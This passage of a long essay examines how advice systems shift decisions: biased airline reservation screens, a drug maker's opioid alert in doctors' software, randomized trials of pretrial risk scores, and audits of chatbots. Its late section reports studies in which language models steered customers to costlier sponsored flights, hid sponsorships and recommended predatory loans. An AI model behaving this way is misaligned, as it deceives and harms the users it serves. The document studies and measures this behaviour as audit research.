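| United, in its dispute with the consultants | roughly half of 13% | none, by assumption |

### The halo effect and the 1984 rules as a test

By the owners' estimates, most of the gain survived after displays became neutral, which suggests that the order of the list had not produced all of it. The Transportation Department attributed what remained to the halo effect, the extra bookings an airline receives because of its ongoing business with the agents who use its system. An agent who deals with American's staff every week may suggest American first, whatever the screen shows.

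Display bias and the halo effect both shift bookings toward the owner, but only display bias tilts the advice itself, so a neutral ranking removes it without removing the halo effect. Agents also had a more practical reason to favour the owner. GAO noted in a later report that a system shared hardware and software with its owner's internal reservations, which may have made the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book. An agent who chose a flight because the system could confirm the last seat was responding to a real advantage, although the owner had created it.

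The comparison between the two periods is a weak test. The rules changed booking fees and access to data at the same time as the displays, so the fall in the owners' gain cannot be attributed to the displays alone. The owners also supplied the estimates for both periods. For the period after 1984, the department's method produced figures as high as 40%, while the owners' method produced at most 15%. The choice of method therefore affected the estimates more than the rule change did.

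Some bias may also have survived the ban. In 1986 Delta Air Lines complained that American published shorter flight times than it intended to achieve, because SABRE ranked faster flights higher. American denied it. If Delta was right, the bias was in the data, so an auditor who inspected SABRE's ranking formula would have found nothing wrong. Delta also calculated that diverting one $200 round trip per month on each of about 50,000 SABRE terminals could move $120 million a year to American. No agent would notice a change of one booking a month. More than a decade later, according to the Federal Register (1997), regulators were still examining a change to Apollo's displays that was said to benefit United.

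The most serious problem is that agents chose their systems. SABRE had 91% of the market in Dallas, where American had a hub, and Apollo had 76% in Denver, where United had one. An agent in Dallas would have sold many American tickets whichever system they used. Some of the gain that owners attributed to their systems may have come from local customers flying with the local airline, and a ban on biased displays would not have removed that part of the gain.

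Studies that tried to adjust for this reached different results. Duliba and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Borenstein of 1,200 routes in the second quarter of 1986. It adjusted for an airline's dominance at the airport and found that owning the local agents' system had a small and statistically insignificant effect. A study by Banker and Johnston, using data on 23 airlines from 1981 to 1985, found a positive and significant effect. Much of its data came from the period of biased displays, which may explain part of the difference. Duliba and colleagues also found that more agency terminals were associated with better airline performance, using models that covered 72 routes over five years and ten airlines over twelve years. They acknowledge that causation can run the other way, since successful airlines can afford more terminals.

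The November 1984 rule change could have been put to better use by comparing SABRE and Apollo agents in the same city before and after it. Suppose that American received 50% of SABRE agents' bookings and 30% of Apollo agents' bookings before the change, and 46% and 34% afterwards. New routes and fares affect both groups, and each agent's long-standing preferences are present in both periods, so the 8-point fall in the gap, from 20 points to 12, is a reasonable estimate of the combined effect of the two biased displays. The remaining 12 points include the halo effect, the practical advantages and the agents' prior preferences, which this comparison cannot separate. It would also miss any habits that agents formed while the screens were biased and kept afterwards.

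### The rules that still apply

By 2004 every US airline that had controlled a reservation system had sold its stake, and the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let the ban on biased displays lapse on 31 July 2004. The department introduced a narrower ban, on undisclosed bias, in *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (Federal Register, 2016).

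That rule remains in force in 2026. *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies it to travel agents' systems, corporate booking tools and flight-search sites that compare several airlines. These systems may favour an airline only if they display a notice at the top of each set of results that the order is not neutral. They must also rank the flights that best fit the user's search above the others, so it seems they can favour an airline mainly among flights that fit about equally well. The notice might not cancel the effect of a biased order, since people in the laboratory moved even toward advice they knew to be useless.

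### An opioid maker's alert in doctors' software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. Drug companies paid it to create alerts, which are messages that suggest a test, an assessment or a treatment plan while the doctor is seeing a patient. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes a pain alert that an unnamed opioid maker paid for. The maker was Purdue Pharma, whose plea agreement with the department includes a conspiracy count over its payments to Practice Fusion.

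The companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. They abandoned it for one that would increase sales of extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. Practice Fusion's March 2015 sales presentation listed two target groups, patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than extended-release ones and less profitable for Purdue. Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The contract also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any particular Purdue product.

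The alert went live in July 2016 and had three stages. The first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain's severity and its effect on the patient's life if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted the doctor to make a follow-up plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. A drop-down menu offered treatments for the plan, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

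Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert, and Purdue's director of electronic marketing and a Practice Fusion salesman proposed edits to make it more likely to increase prescriptions. The marketing director asked for an option to record that the doctor had started an extended-release opioid, expecting this to prompt another look at the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of prescribing these drugs, approved the change. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which set out the criminal charges, adds that the marketing team chose the pain questionnaire and that its director helped define chronic pain and had to approve the conditions that triggered the alert.

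The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines on opioids for chronic pain in March 2016, four months before the launch. People working on the alert at both companies read the guidelines but did not follow them. The alert also departed from the official quality measure attached to the contract.

| Guidance | Alert |
|---|---|
| CDC: start opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs | Offered both kinds together, including for patients who had never taken opioids |
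| CDC: keep extended-release drugs for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them for less than severe pain, and for separate episodes of short-term pain within three months |
| CDC: prefer treatments without opioids | Listed opioids on equal terms with the alternatives |
| Quality measure: make a follow-up plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only when the pain was chronic or repeatedly scored 4 or more |

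The companies took most of the treatment menu from a medical journal article about opioid abuse and added opioids to the menu. The article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. It also listed risk factors for overdose and ways to prevent misuse, such as screening questionnaires and urine tests, but the companies left all of these out.

The alert's bias came from how often it directed attention to pain and from the warnings it omitted. Its menu did not favour the sponsor through the order of options, as the airline screens did. It listed treatments alphabetically, with opioids seventh of ten, and named no brand. Asking about pain is good medicine, and each treatment on the menu is right for some patients. An auditor would have found the bias by comparing the alert with the guidelines line by line, but not by checking only whether the software recommended Purdue's drugs,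 as one might check a chatbot's answers for drug advertising.

### What the companies promised and measured

In April 2015, Practice Fusion used a model to forecast that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in opioid revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. It estimated Purdue's return at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. An employee told colleagues to keep these figures out of the written proposal and explain them to the client in person. According to the charges, Purdue estimated in a summary that September that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids, eight times Practice Fusion's figure, but expected a return of only two to one. A later calculation lowered the return to 1.31 to one. These forecasts are evidence of what the companies wanted from the alert, but they differ too much to be good evidence of its effects.

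The companies also looked at actual prescribing. By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared in 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. At a meeting that December, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had shifted generally from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch, most of all in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. This before-and-after comparison has the usual weaknesses, but it is somewhat more suggestive than most because the CDC had just advised doctors to move in the opposite direction.

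The same presentation showed that 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share of any treatment compared. Doctors may give these drugs to patients whose pain is hardest to treat, so the figure does not prove the drugs worked badly. But it gave neither company any reason to think the shift was helping patients.

In public, the companies presented a different result. A symposium poster reported that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The poster measured what doctors wrote in care plans, not what they prescribed, and it left out extended-release opioids. It also reported that doctors who received the alert completed thousands more care plans each month, so the share could fall even if more plans mentioned opioids. For example, if doctors went from 1,000 plans with 331 mentioning opioids to 2,000 plans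 with 404 mentioning them, the share would fall from 33.1% to 20.2% while the number of plans mentioning opioids rose by 73.

The alert ran until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In its charges, the Department of Justice concluded from this difference that the alert had caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The law firm Bricker, in *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*, attributes the estimate to Practice Fusion's own analysis.

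The estimate is plausible but has a serious weakness. High pain scores and diagnoses of chronic pain triggered two of the alert's three stages, so doctors who often saw it probably treated more patients in pain and would have prescribed more opioids anyway. In October 2016, Purdue's marketing staff discussed comparing a "test group" of providers with a "control group", but nothing in the charges indicates that doctors were randomly assigned to either.

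Even if the estimate is right, no one could have seen the effect in any single visit. If there were 50,000 additional prescriptions, that would be one for every 4,600 alerts.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) divides this into just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture for the pain alert and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered allegations, which the company did not admit, about 13 other sponsored alerts and false claims about the software's capabilities, so the total does not measure the harm the pain alert did. Under the agreement, an independent body must approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion uses it.

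### Withholding the ranking or the alert at random

A simple experiment would have exposed the drift in both cases. For each search, American could have had SABRE randomly choose between listing American's flights first and using a neutral order, then compared American's share of bookings under each. The same agents, with the same ties to American, would have made both sets of bookings, so the halo effect could not have explained a difference. Detecting a 5-point shift would have taken about 1,600 bookings per group, which tens of thousands of terminals could have supplied very quickly. To keep agents from adapting to a list that changed from search to search, American could instead have assigned each agency a single order.

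The halo effect is harder to isolate, because an experimenter would have to randomly assign airlines' systems to agencies. Researchers can instead follow agencies that changed systems, as 1,107 of 24,693 did in 1986, and compare each agency before and after the change. However, an agency may have switched because it already planned to sell more flights on the airline that owned the new system.

The right comparison for the pain alert is between visits where it appeared and visits where it would have appeared but the software withheld it. Software can record when it withholds an alert. Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016), in *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, ran an opioid misuse alert silently before launch and found that it would have fired in about 22% of the visits in which doctors prescribed the drugs it covered. They used the silent period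 to collect baseline data and adjust the triggers. If Practice Fusion had randomly kept the pain alert silent for some doctors, as courts later did with risk scores for judges, both groups of visits would have had the same mix of patients in pain.

The experiment would have to be large because the outcome is rare. Suppose doctors wrote 500,000 extended-release prescriptions after the 230 million alerts, and the alerts caused 50,000 of them. The sample-size formula then gives about 720,000 visits per group. At the rate of the first five months, the software would have reached that number in about ten days. Assigning doctors instead of visits to groups would take longer because one doctor's decisions resemble each other, but 97,000 providers were available.

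Only the companies could have run these tests, and they had little reason to want the results on record. The Department of Justice's charges quote a Purdue physician who listed concerns about the alert, including that "it can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions).

The same records would also help researchers judge whether the drift was harmful. If passengers in the owner-first group paid more or flew at less convenient times, the biased order harmed them. If the additional prescriptions went to patients who had never taken opioids, or whose pain was not severe, the alert moved doctors away from the guidelines.

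## Risk scores given to judges at random

Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have run experiments in which court staff calculated a risk score for people awaiting trial, and the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases. An experiment of this kind would have measured the effect of Practice Fusion's pain alert. Nobody stood to sell anything through the risk score, so the relevant drift is toward harsher or more lenient decisions.

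### The Public Safety Assessment

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go free until trial and on what conditions. The judge weighs the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. But the person has not been convicted, so needless detention is also a serious mistake.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and has a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not sex or race. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development, and dozens of US jurisdictions give it to judges. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. Judges are free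 to ignore the recommendation.

### Even and odd case numbers in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for all of them. The judge received a printout of the scores, the inputs and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Alternation is not strictly random, but only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not push a case into one group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

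Random assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results are preliminary and cover the first 12 months, counting only each person's first arrest in that time. This leaves 1,891 cases, all before one judge. The judge could accept a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or impose cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. Some people pay cash bail, so imposing it does not always lead to detention.

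The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% of cases with it. The table breaks this down, with differences and approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published case counts.

| Group | Cases | Cash bail without PSA | Cash bail with PSA | Difference in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,891 | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−4 to +4) |
| Women | 400 | 20.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 (−12 to +3) |
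| Men | 1,491 | 26.4% | 28.2% | +1.9 (−3 to +6) |
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% | +1.2 (−5 to +8) |
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% | +2.4 (−4 to +9) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 1,212 | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 (−7 to +0.4) |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 679 | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 (+1 to +16) |

The overall estimate is close to zero, but the trial cannot rule out a drift of 4 percentage points in either direction. A drift of that size would mean four more or four fewer people facing cash bail in every hundred arrests.

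The PSA may have made the judge more lenient with women and harsher with men, though neither difference is statistically clear on its own. Imai and colleagues also fitted a model that accounted for charges and criminal history. In it, the PSA appeared to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for higher-risk men, which widened the gap between men and women of similar risk. The widening was clearest in the analysis of violent crime. Imai and colleagues found no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men, and there were too few women to compare by race.

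The researchers call the result for women and men suggestive, which seems right. They also compared five age groups and three kinds of outcome, and so many comparisons would produce a few differences of this size by chance. Sex is not an input to the PSA, so the pattern could come from something else that differs between men and women, such as their criminal records.

### How opposite pushes cancel

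The last two rows of the table are the most informative. They come from counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which analyses a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge imposed cash bail less often when the PSA recommended against it and more often when the PSA recommended it. Write *p* for the share of cases with a cash-bail recommendation, *c* for the change in the cash-bail rate in those cases, and *s* for the change in the others. Then

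drift toward cash bail = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

change in agreement with the PSA = *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *s*

In Dane County *p* was 36%, so the harsher push contributed about +3.0 points and the lenient push about −2.2. They nearly cancel in the first formula and add up to about 5 points in the second. The direct count in Ben-Michael and colleagues puts the rise in agreement at 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is clear evidence that the PSA influenced the judge. (The formulas differ slightly from the direct counts because the two groups did not contain exactly the same mix of recommendations.)

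The shifts toward and away from cash bail cancelled partly by luck. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge alone imposed it in 25%. Without seeing the PSA, the judge released people against its recommendation in 20.7% of cases and imposed cash bail against it in 9.4%. If the judge only ever moved toward the recommendation, seeing it reversed about 15% of those releases and 23% of those cash bail decisions. The judge thus seems to have followed the PSA more readily when it was lenient, though the gap between 15% and 23% could easily be chance. If the judge had given way in 20% of both kinds of disagreement, decisions would have drifted about 2 percentage points toward cash bail.

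To test separately whether harsh advice leads to more cash bail and lenient advice to less, an evaluator needs to know what the advice would have been in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. This was possible in Dane County because staff calculated the PSA for everyone. The evaluator should choose how to split the cases before looking at the results. Running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each should meet a stricter standard, such as 2.5% instead of 5%. Neither shift in Dane County meets that standard alone, but the rise in agreement with the advice, which pools them, meets it easily. Splitting cases by recommendation would still miss any opposite effects that cancel out within one group.

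### The outcomes nobody sees

Agreeing with the PSA more often is an improvement only if the PSA is right. A court can make two mistakes. It can release someone who then offends, which eventually shows up in the records. It can also impose cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble if released, which no record can show because the release never happened.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to measure how the PSA changes the number of people who face needless cash bail, even though that number can't be observed. Cases were assigned at random, so the groups with and without the PSA should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 50 are released and behave well when the judge doesn't see the PSA, and 55 when the judge does. Then five fewer people per 100 face needless cash bail with the PSA, however many of the 100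 would behave well if released. The calculation assumes that the PSA affects a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which is reasonable if defendants don't know whether the judge saw it.

Measured this way, the judge's overall error rate did not change significantly with the PSA. The judge followed it more often, but there is no good evidence that decisions improved.

No court let the PSA decide alone, so its error rate is harder to estimate. When the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended release, nobody can know what the person would have done if released. The researchers calculated the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone did significantly worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judge had seen its recommendation. It tended to recommend cash bail for more people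 who would not have offended. This comparison treats needless cash bail as equally bad as releasing someone who then offends, so someone who cared much more about preventing crime could rank the PSA and the judge differently.

Imai and colleagues sorted people by what they would do under each decision the judge could make. The Utah study uses the same idea with slightly different names.

| Offends if released? | Offends if given cash bail? | Name | Effect of cash bail |
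|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe | Needlessly harsh |
| Yes | No | Preventable | Prevents an offence |
| Yes | Yes | Risky (in Utah, "hopeless") | Prevents nothing |
| No | Yes | Backlash (Utah only) | Leads to an offence |

The Dane County analysis assumed that the last row was empty. A useful score would lead the judge to impose more cash bail on preventable cases and less on safe ones.

Nobody can tell which row a particular person belongs in, because the judge makes only one of the two decisions. Researchers can estimate how many people belong in each row by comparing people with similar records who received different decisions. The comparison is fair only if the judge had no other information that also predicts behaviour. That is doubtful in Dane County, where the judge sometimes heard about jobs and family ties that were missing from the data. Imai and colleagues checked how much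 such information would matter and found largely similar results, though with great uncertainty for women.

They estimated that 67% of people were safe with respect to missing court, and over 90% with respect to violent crime. The PSA had little overall effect on decisions for any group when the outcome was a missed court date or new crime. There was inconclusive evidence that it led to harsher decisions for people at risk of committing violent crime. A signature bond was the best choice for most people unless an offence or missed court date was considered far worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. The PSA's recommendations may therefore have been too harsh for this county.

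### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial, with 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. The judges worked online from written files, without hearings. The researchers obtained everything the judges had seen, including the officers' sworn statements, so their sorting of defendants is better supported than the one in Dane County.

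In Utah the judges were harsher than the PSA. The published counts allow a comparison of how often each arrangement led to release without cash bail:

| Who decides | Released without cash bail |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 18% |
| Judge with PSA | 24% |
| PSA alone, if the court always followed it | about 65% |

Seeing the PSA moved the judges about 5 percentage points toward release, with an interval of roughly 4 to 7 points given the number of cases. Nearly all of the movement came from people for whom the PSA recommended release. Their release rate rose from 20% to 28%, while the rate for everyone else rose from 15% to 16%, and there was almost no movement away from release to offset these increases.

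The PSA therefore produced a clear drift toward leniency in Utah and no clear drift in Dane County. Judges' habits and the local rules for turning scores into recommendations differ. An output audit of the PSA would have found neither result, because the direction of drift depends on how the advice compares with what the judges would have done without it.

Whether the drift in Utah was an improvement depends on which outcomes one most wants to avoid. Imai and colleagues assigned losses to cash bail and to new offences, and added a penalty for regret, for example when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have been safe. They then estimated which arrangement had the lowest average loss. When they assigned a larger loss to cash bail, the judge with the PSA did better than the judge alone under a wider range of other assumptions. The same method can evaluate the PSA alone, because its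 recommendation is on record for every case. Since the PSA alone would release so many more people, its ranking should depend even more on the losses chosen.

The score did contain useful information. Among people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, 9.8% of those for whom the PSA favoured release had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 17.4% of the others. This difference is a reason for judges to consider the score, but it doesn't show how the people given cash bail would have behaved if released.

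### When the judge learns from the score

In both trials a judge could see the PSA in one case and not in the next. A judge who notices that the PSA gives a lot of weight to missed court dates may begin to do the same in cases without it. Suppose a judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases before the trial, and seeing the PSA raises that to 31%. If the new habit carries over completely to cases without the PSA, both groups end up at 31% and the trial shows no effect. Comparing the judge's decisions in cases without the PSA with those from the year before might reveal the change, although other things could have changed in the meantime.

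Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over in Dane County by checking whether the number of cases with a PSA on one hearing day was related to the judge's decisions on the next. They found no sign of a relationship (p = 0.71; a value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an effect). But their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only an influence strong enough to nearly triple the odds of a harsher decision.

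Raji and Liu raise a more basic problem with the test. Because the judge saw the PSA in about half of all cases throughout the trial, a habit that depends on average exposure would form early and then stay the same. A test for changes from one day to the next would miss it.

The design can also change how readily the judge follows the advice, as their models illustrate. They define responsiveness as the probability that a judge adopts the recommendation when it conflicts with the judge's own view. In the simplest version,

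responsiveness = *b* + *a* × share of cases in which the judge sees the score

where *b* is the judge's basic responsiveness and *a* is the effect of seeing the score more often. Without the PSA, the Dane County judge disagreed with it in 30% of cases. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 points, which implies a responsiveness of about 0.19. That figure is consistent with *b* = 0.19 and *a* = 0, in which case full adoption would have the same effect as the trial. It is equally consistent with *b* = 0.09 and *a* = 0.2. Responsiveness under full adoption would then be 0.29, and agreement would rise by almost 9 points. A trial that shows one judge the score in half of the cases cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

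In another of their models, judges who learn that the score has been wrong trust it less, so a trial of an inaccurate score would understate the influence of a better one. Raji and Liu also ran simulations with the Dane County data. When simulated judges became more responsive with exposure, redistributing the PSA cases among them changed the estimated effect by a factor of as much as ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The tenfold change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the data included only 154 non-white women and even a small change can multiply an effect that starts near zero.

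### Randomizing by case, judge or period

An evaluator can reduce carry-over by assigning something larger than a single case, at the cost of precision.

| What chance assigns | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, as in Dane County | The same judge decides both groups, so differences between judges cancel | Habits carry over, and the judge sees the score only part of the time |
| Defendants, as in Utah | A person arrested again stays in the same group | The judge still sees both kinds of case |
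| Judges | Each judge sees the score always or never | Judges differ greatly, so the trial needs many of them |
| Periods, such as months | Each judge sees the score always or never for a while, and serves as their own comparison | Habits can outlast the period, and other conditions change over time |

Randomly assigning judges to see the score or not solves the problem most directly, provided they don't discuss the score with each other. But each judge then counts as roughly one observation, however many cases they decide. If judges' cash-bail rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 63 judges in each group to detect a drift of 5 points, by the usual sample-size formula. Measuring each judge's change from the year before can reduce that number. If those changes typically vary by only 4 points, about 10 judges per group would be enough,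 though the formula is less reliable with so few.

Assigning periods at random is more practical for a small court. For example, a judge might see the PSA in every case in some months and in none in others. The evaluator could discard the first week or two after each switch to let old habits fade, but anything the judge had learned permanently from the PSA could still affect decisions in the months without it. A single switch from "off" to "on" would be little better than a before-and-after comparison, so the trial needs many periods. The court should also keep the schedule private, or lawyers could try to time their hearings.

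A large court system could combine the methods by randomly assigning judges to see the score in none, half or all of their cases, and randomly choosing which cases show the score for the "half" group. Comparing the "none" and "half" judges on cases without the score would measure carry-over. Comparing the "half" and "all" judges on cases with the score would show whether frequent exposure changes how much judges follow it. Raji and Liu recommend more work on such two-level designs, which economists already use to study programmes for job seekers by treating different shares of people in different labour markets. Dane County could not have used this design with one judge, but a state with hundreds of judges could.

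## Testing the advice itself: voting aids, sponsored products and drug advertisements

The courts in Wisconsin and Utah opened their case files to researchers. Chatbot companies seldom give outsiders comparable access, so an outsider can usually do only an output audit. The auditor then needs something to compare the chatbot's answers with, because a chatbot that recommends the same airline nine times in ten may be biased or may be recommending the best airline.

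In a known-answer test, auditors invent users, work out beforehand which option suits each of them best, and count how often the chatbot names it. This can show whether the chatbot's errors favor particular options, but not why. To find the cause, auditors need a single-change test, in which they send two versions of the same question that differ in one detail, such as which company pays a commission.

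### Invented voters with a known best match

Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority ran a known-answer test on four chatbots. According to Particle.news' *Dutch Regulator Warns Voters Off AI Chatbots After Tests Show Skew*, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and the inputs were simulated voter profiles that matched the positions of Dutch parties. The authority compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that show voters which parties best fit their preferences.

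The authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that in over 56% of cases, first place went to either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

How bad this is depends on the profiles, since 56% would be about right if half of the invented voters really belonged with those two parties. The tilt toward a party is

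tilt = share of answers that put the party first − share of profiles that the party fits best

If the profiles were divided evenly among 14 parties, for example, the two parties would fit 14% of them, and their combined tilt would be 42 points. Another of the authority's findings is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the mix of profiles. The chatbots almost never put the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK first, even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties. If the errors had been careless but unbiased, every party would have lost some voters to other parties and gained some from them.

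The chatbots often identified the correct side of politics but recommended the wrong party. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), they tended to match right-wing preferences with the PVV, which came first in 30% of cases, and left-wing preferences with GroenLinks-PvdA, which came first in 25%. An auditor who counted only left and right would have found a near balance.

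The authority attributed the results to how chatbots work, including training data that nobody can check and online information that may be wrong or out of date. It did not find that any company had intended to favour a party. The two parties had won the most seats at the previous election, so they may appear most often in the models' training text. A known-answer test cannot confirm this guess.

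A Danish study from February and March 2026 found a similar pattern. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from real politicians' answers to an election questionnaire. One would expect a model to recommend the politician's own party to such a voter. The models, which included versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

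Brandl and colleagues also had the models fill in the questionnaire. Their answers placed all of them at the political centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. But of the three parties the models recommended too often, one is on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. Therefore, a model's own answers to political questions are a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

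Both tests depend on an answer key that may be imperfect, because politicians sometimes disagree with their own party and a voting tool's result depends on which issues its makers included. These problems could explain why a chatbot confuses two similar parties, but not why it almost never names a party whose positions match the profile exactly. The Danish models worked only from what they had learned in training, so a chatbot that looks up party programmes might do better.

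The effect on the election was probably much smaller than the tilt in the advice, since few voters planned to ask AI how to vote. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### Changing who pays

Commercial advice seldom has one right answer, but an auditor can change who pays for a recommendation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as a flight-booking assistant in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. In the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, they suggested that the model prioritise certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but it could still put the customer first. In the basic test, the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one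 that cost almost twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the rates varied too much to be a good guide to how the newer ones behave.

The basic test is one of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues defined. The table gives some of the higher rates for each conflict.

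| Situation | Answer that favours the company | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a flight | Recommends the expensive sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83% |
| The customer asks to book a particular airline | Brings up a sponsored alternative | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The model describes both flights | Describes the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Qwen 3 Next 66% |
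| The sponsorship might put the customer off | Does not mention it | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leaves out the price | Qwen 3 Next 24% |
| A student asks for help with a maths problem the model can solve | Recommends a sponsored study service | Gemini 3 Pro 31% |
| A sponsor sells something harmful, such as a predatory loan | Recommends it | GPT-5.1 71% |

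Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a sponsored flight was no more likely than its rival to be the better one. An impartial model would therefore have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half of the time. Grok did so 96% of the time (third row), which shows a clear tilt towards sponsors. The researchers found no false statement about price, duration or stops in any model's answers, so checking each answer for accuracy would have missed this tilt.

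The first row is harder to interpret, because 83% is a rate and tilt is a difference. The 83% equals the tilt only if Grok would never have recommended the expensive flight without the sponsorship. That assumption is nearly right when price is the main difference between the flights, but some models might recommend an expensive flight to a rich customer anyway. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested a privileged occupation, and to 49% of the others. An identical trial without a sponsor would show how much of this gap is due to sponsorship.

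To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β its sensitivity to what the extra cost means to the customer, and γ its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models had a high α and a positive β, but γ was less consistent. The suggestion in the prompt therefore seems to have mattered more than the money at stake, though models that nearly always recommended the sponsor could hardly do so more often when the commission rose.

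Telling a model to be fair does not reliably reduce sponsored recommendations. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. Changing the customer's wording worked better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tested four prompts that a customer could add. The most effective, a request for a neutral table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. The bias an audit finds therefore depends heavily on how its questions are worded, and auditors should take their questions from real users, few of whom will think to ask for a neutral table.

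### A drug advertisement before the question

Wu and colleagues put the sponsor in the deployer's instructions. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether an advertisement could bias advice towards a product without any instruction to favour it. Their paper, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026.

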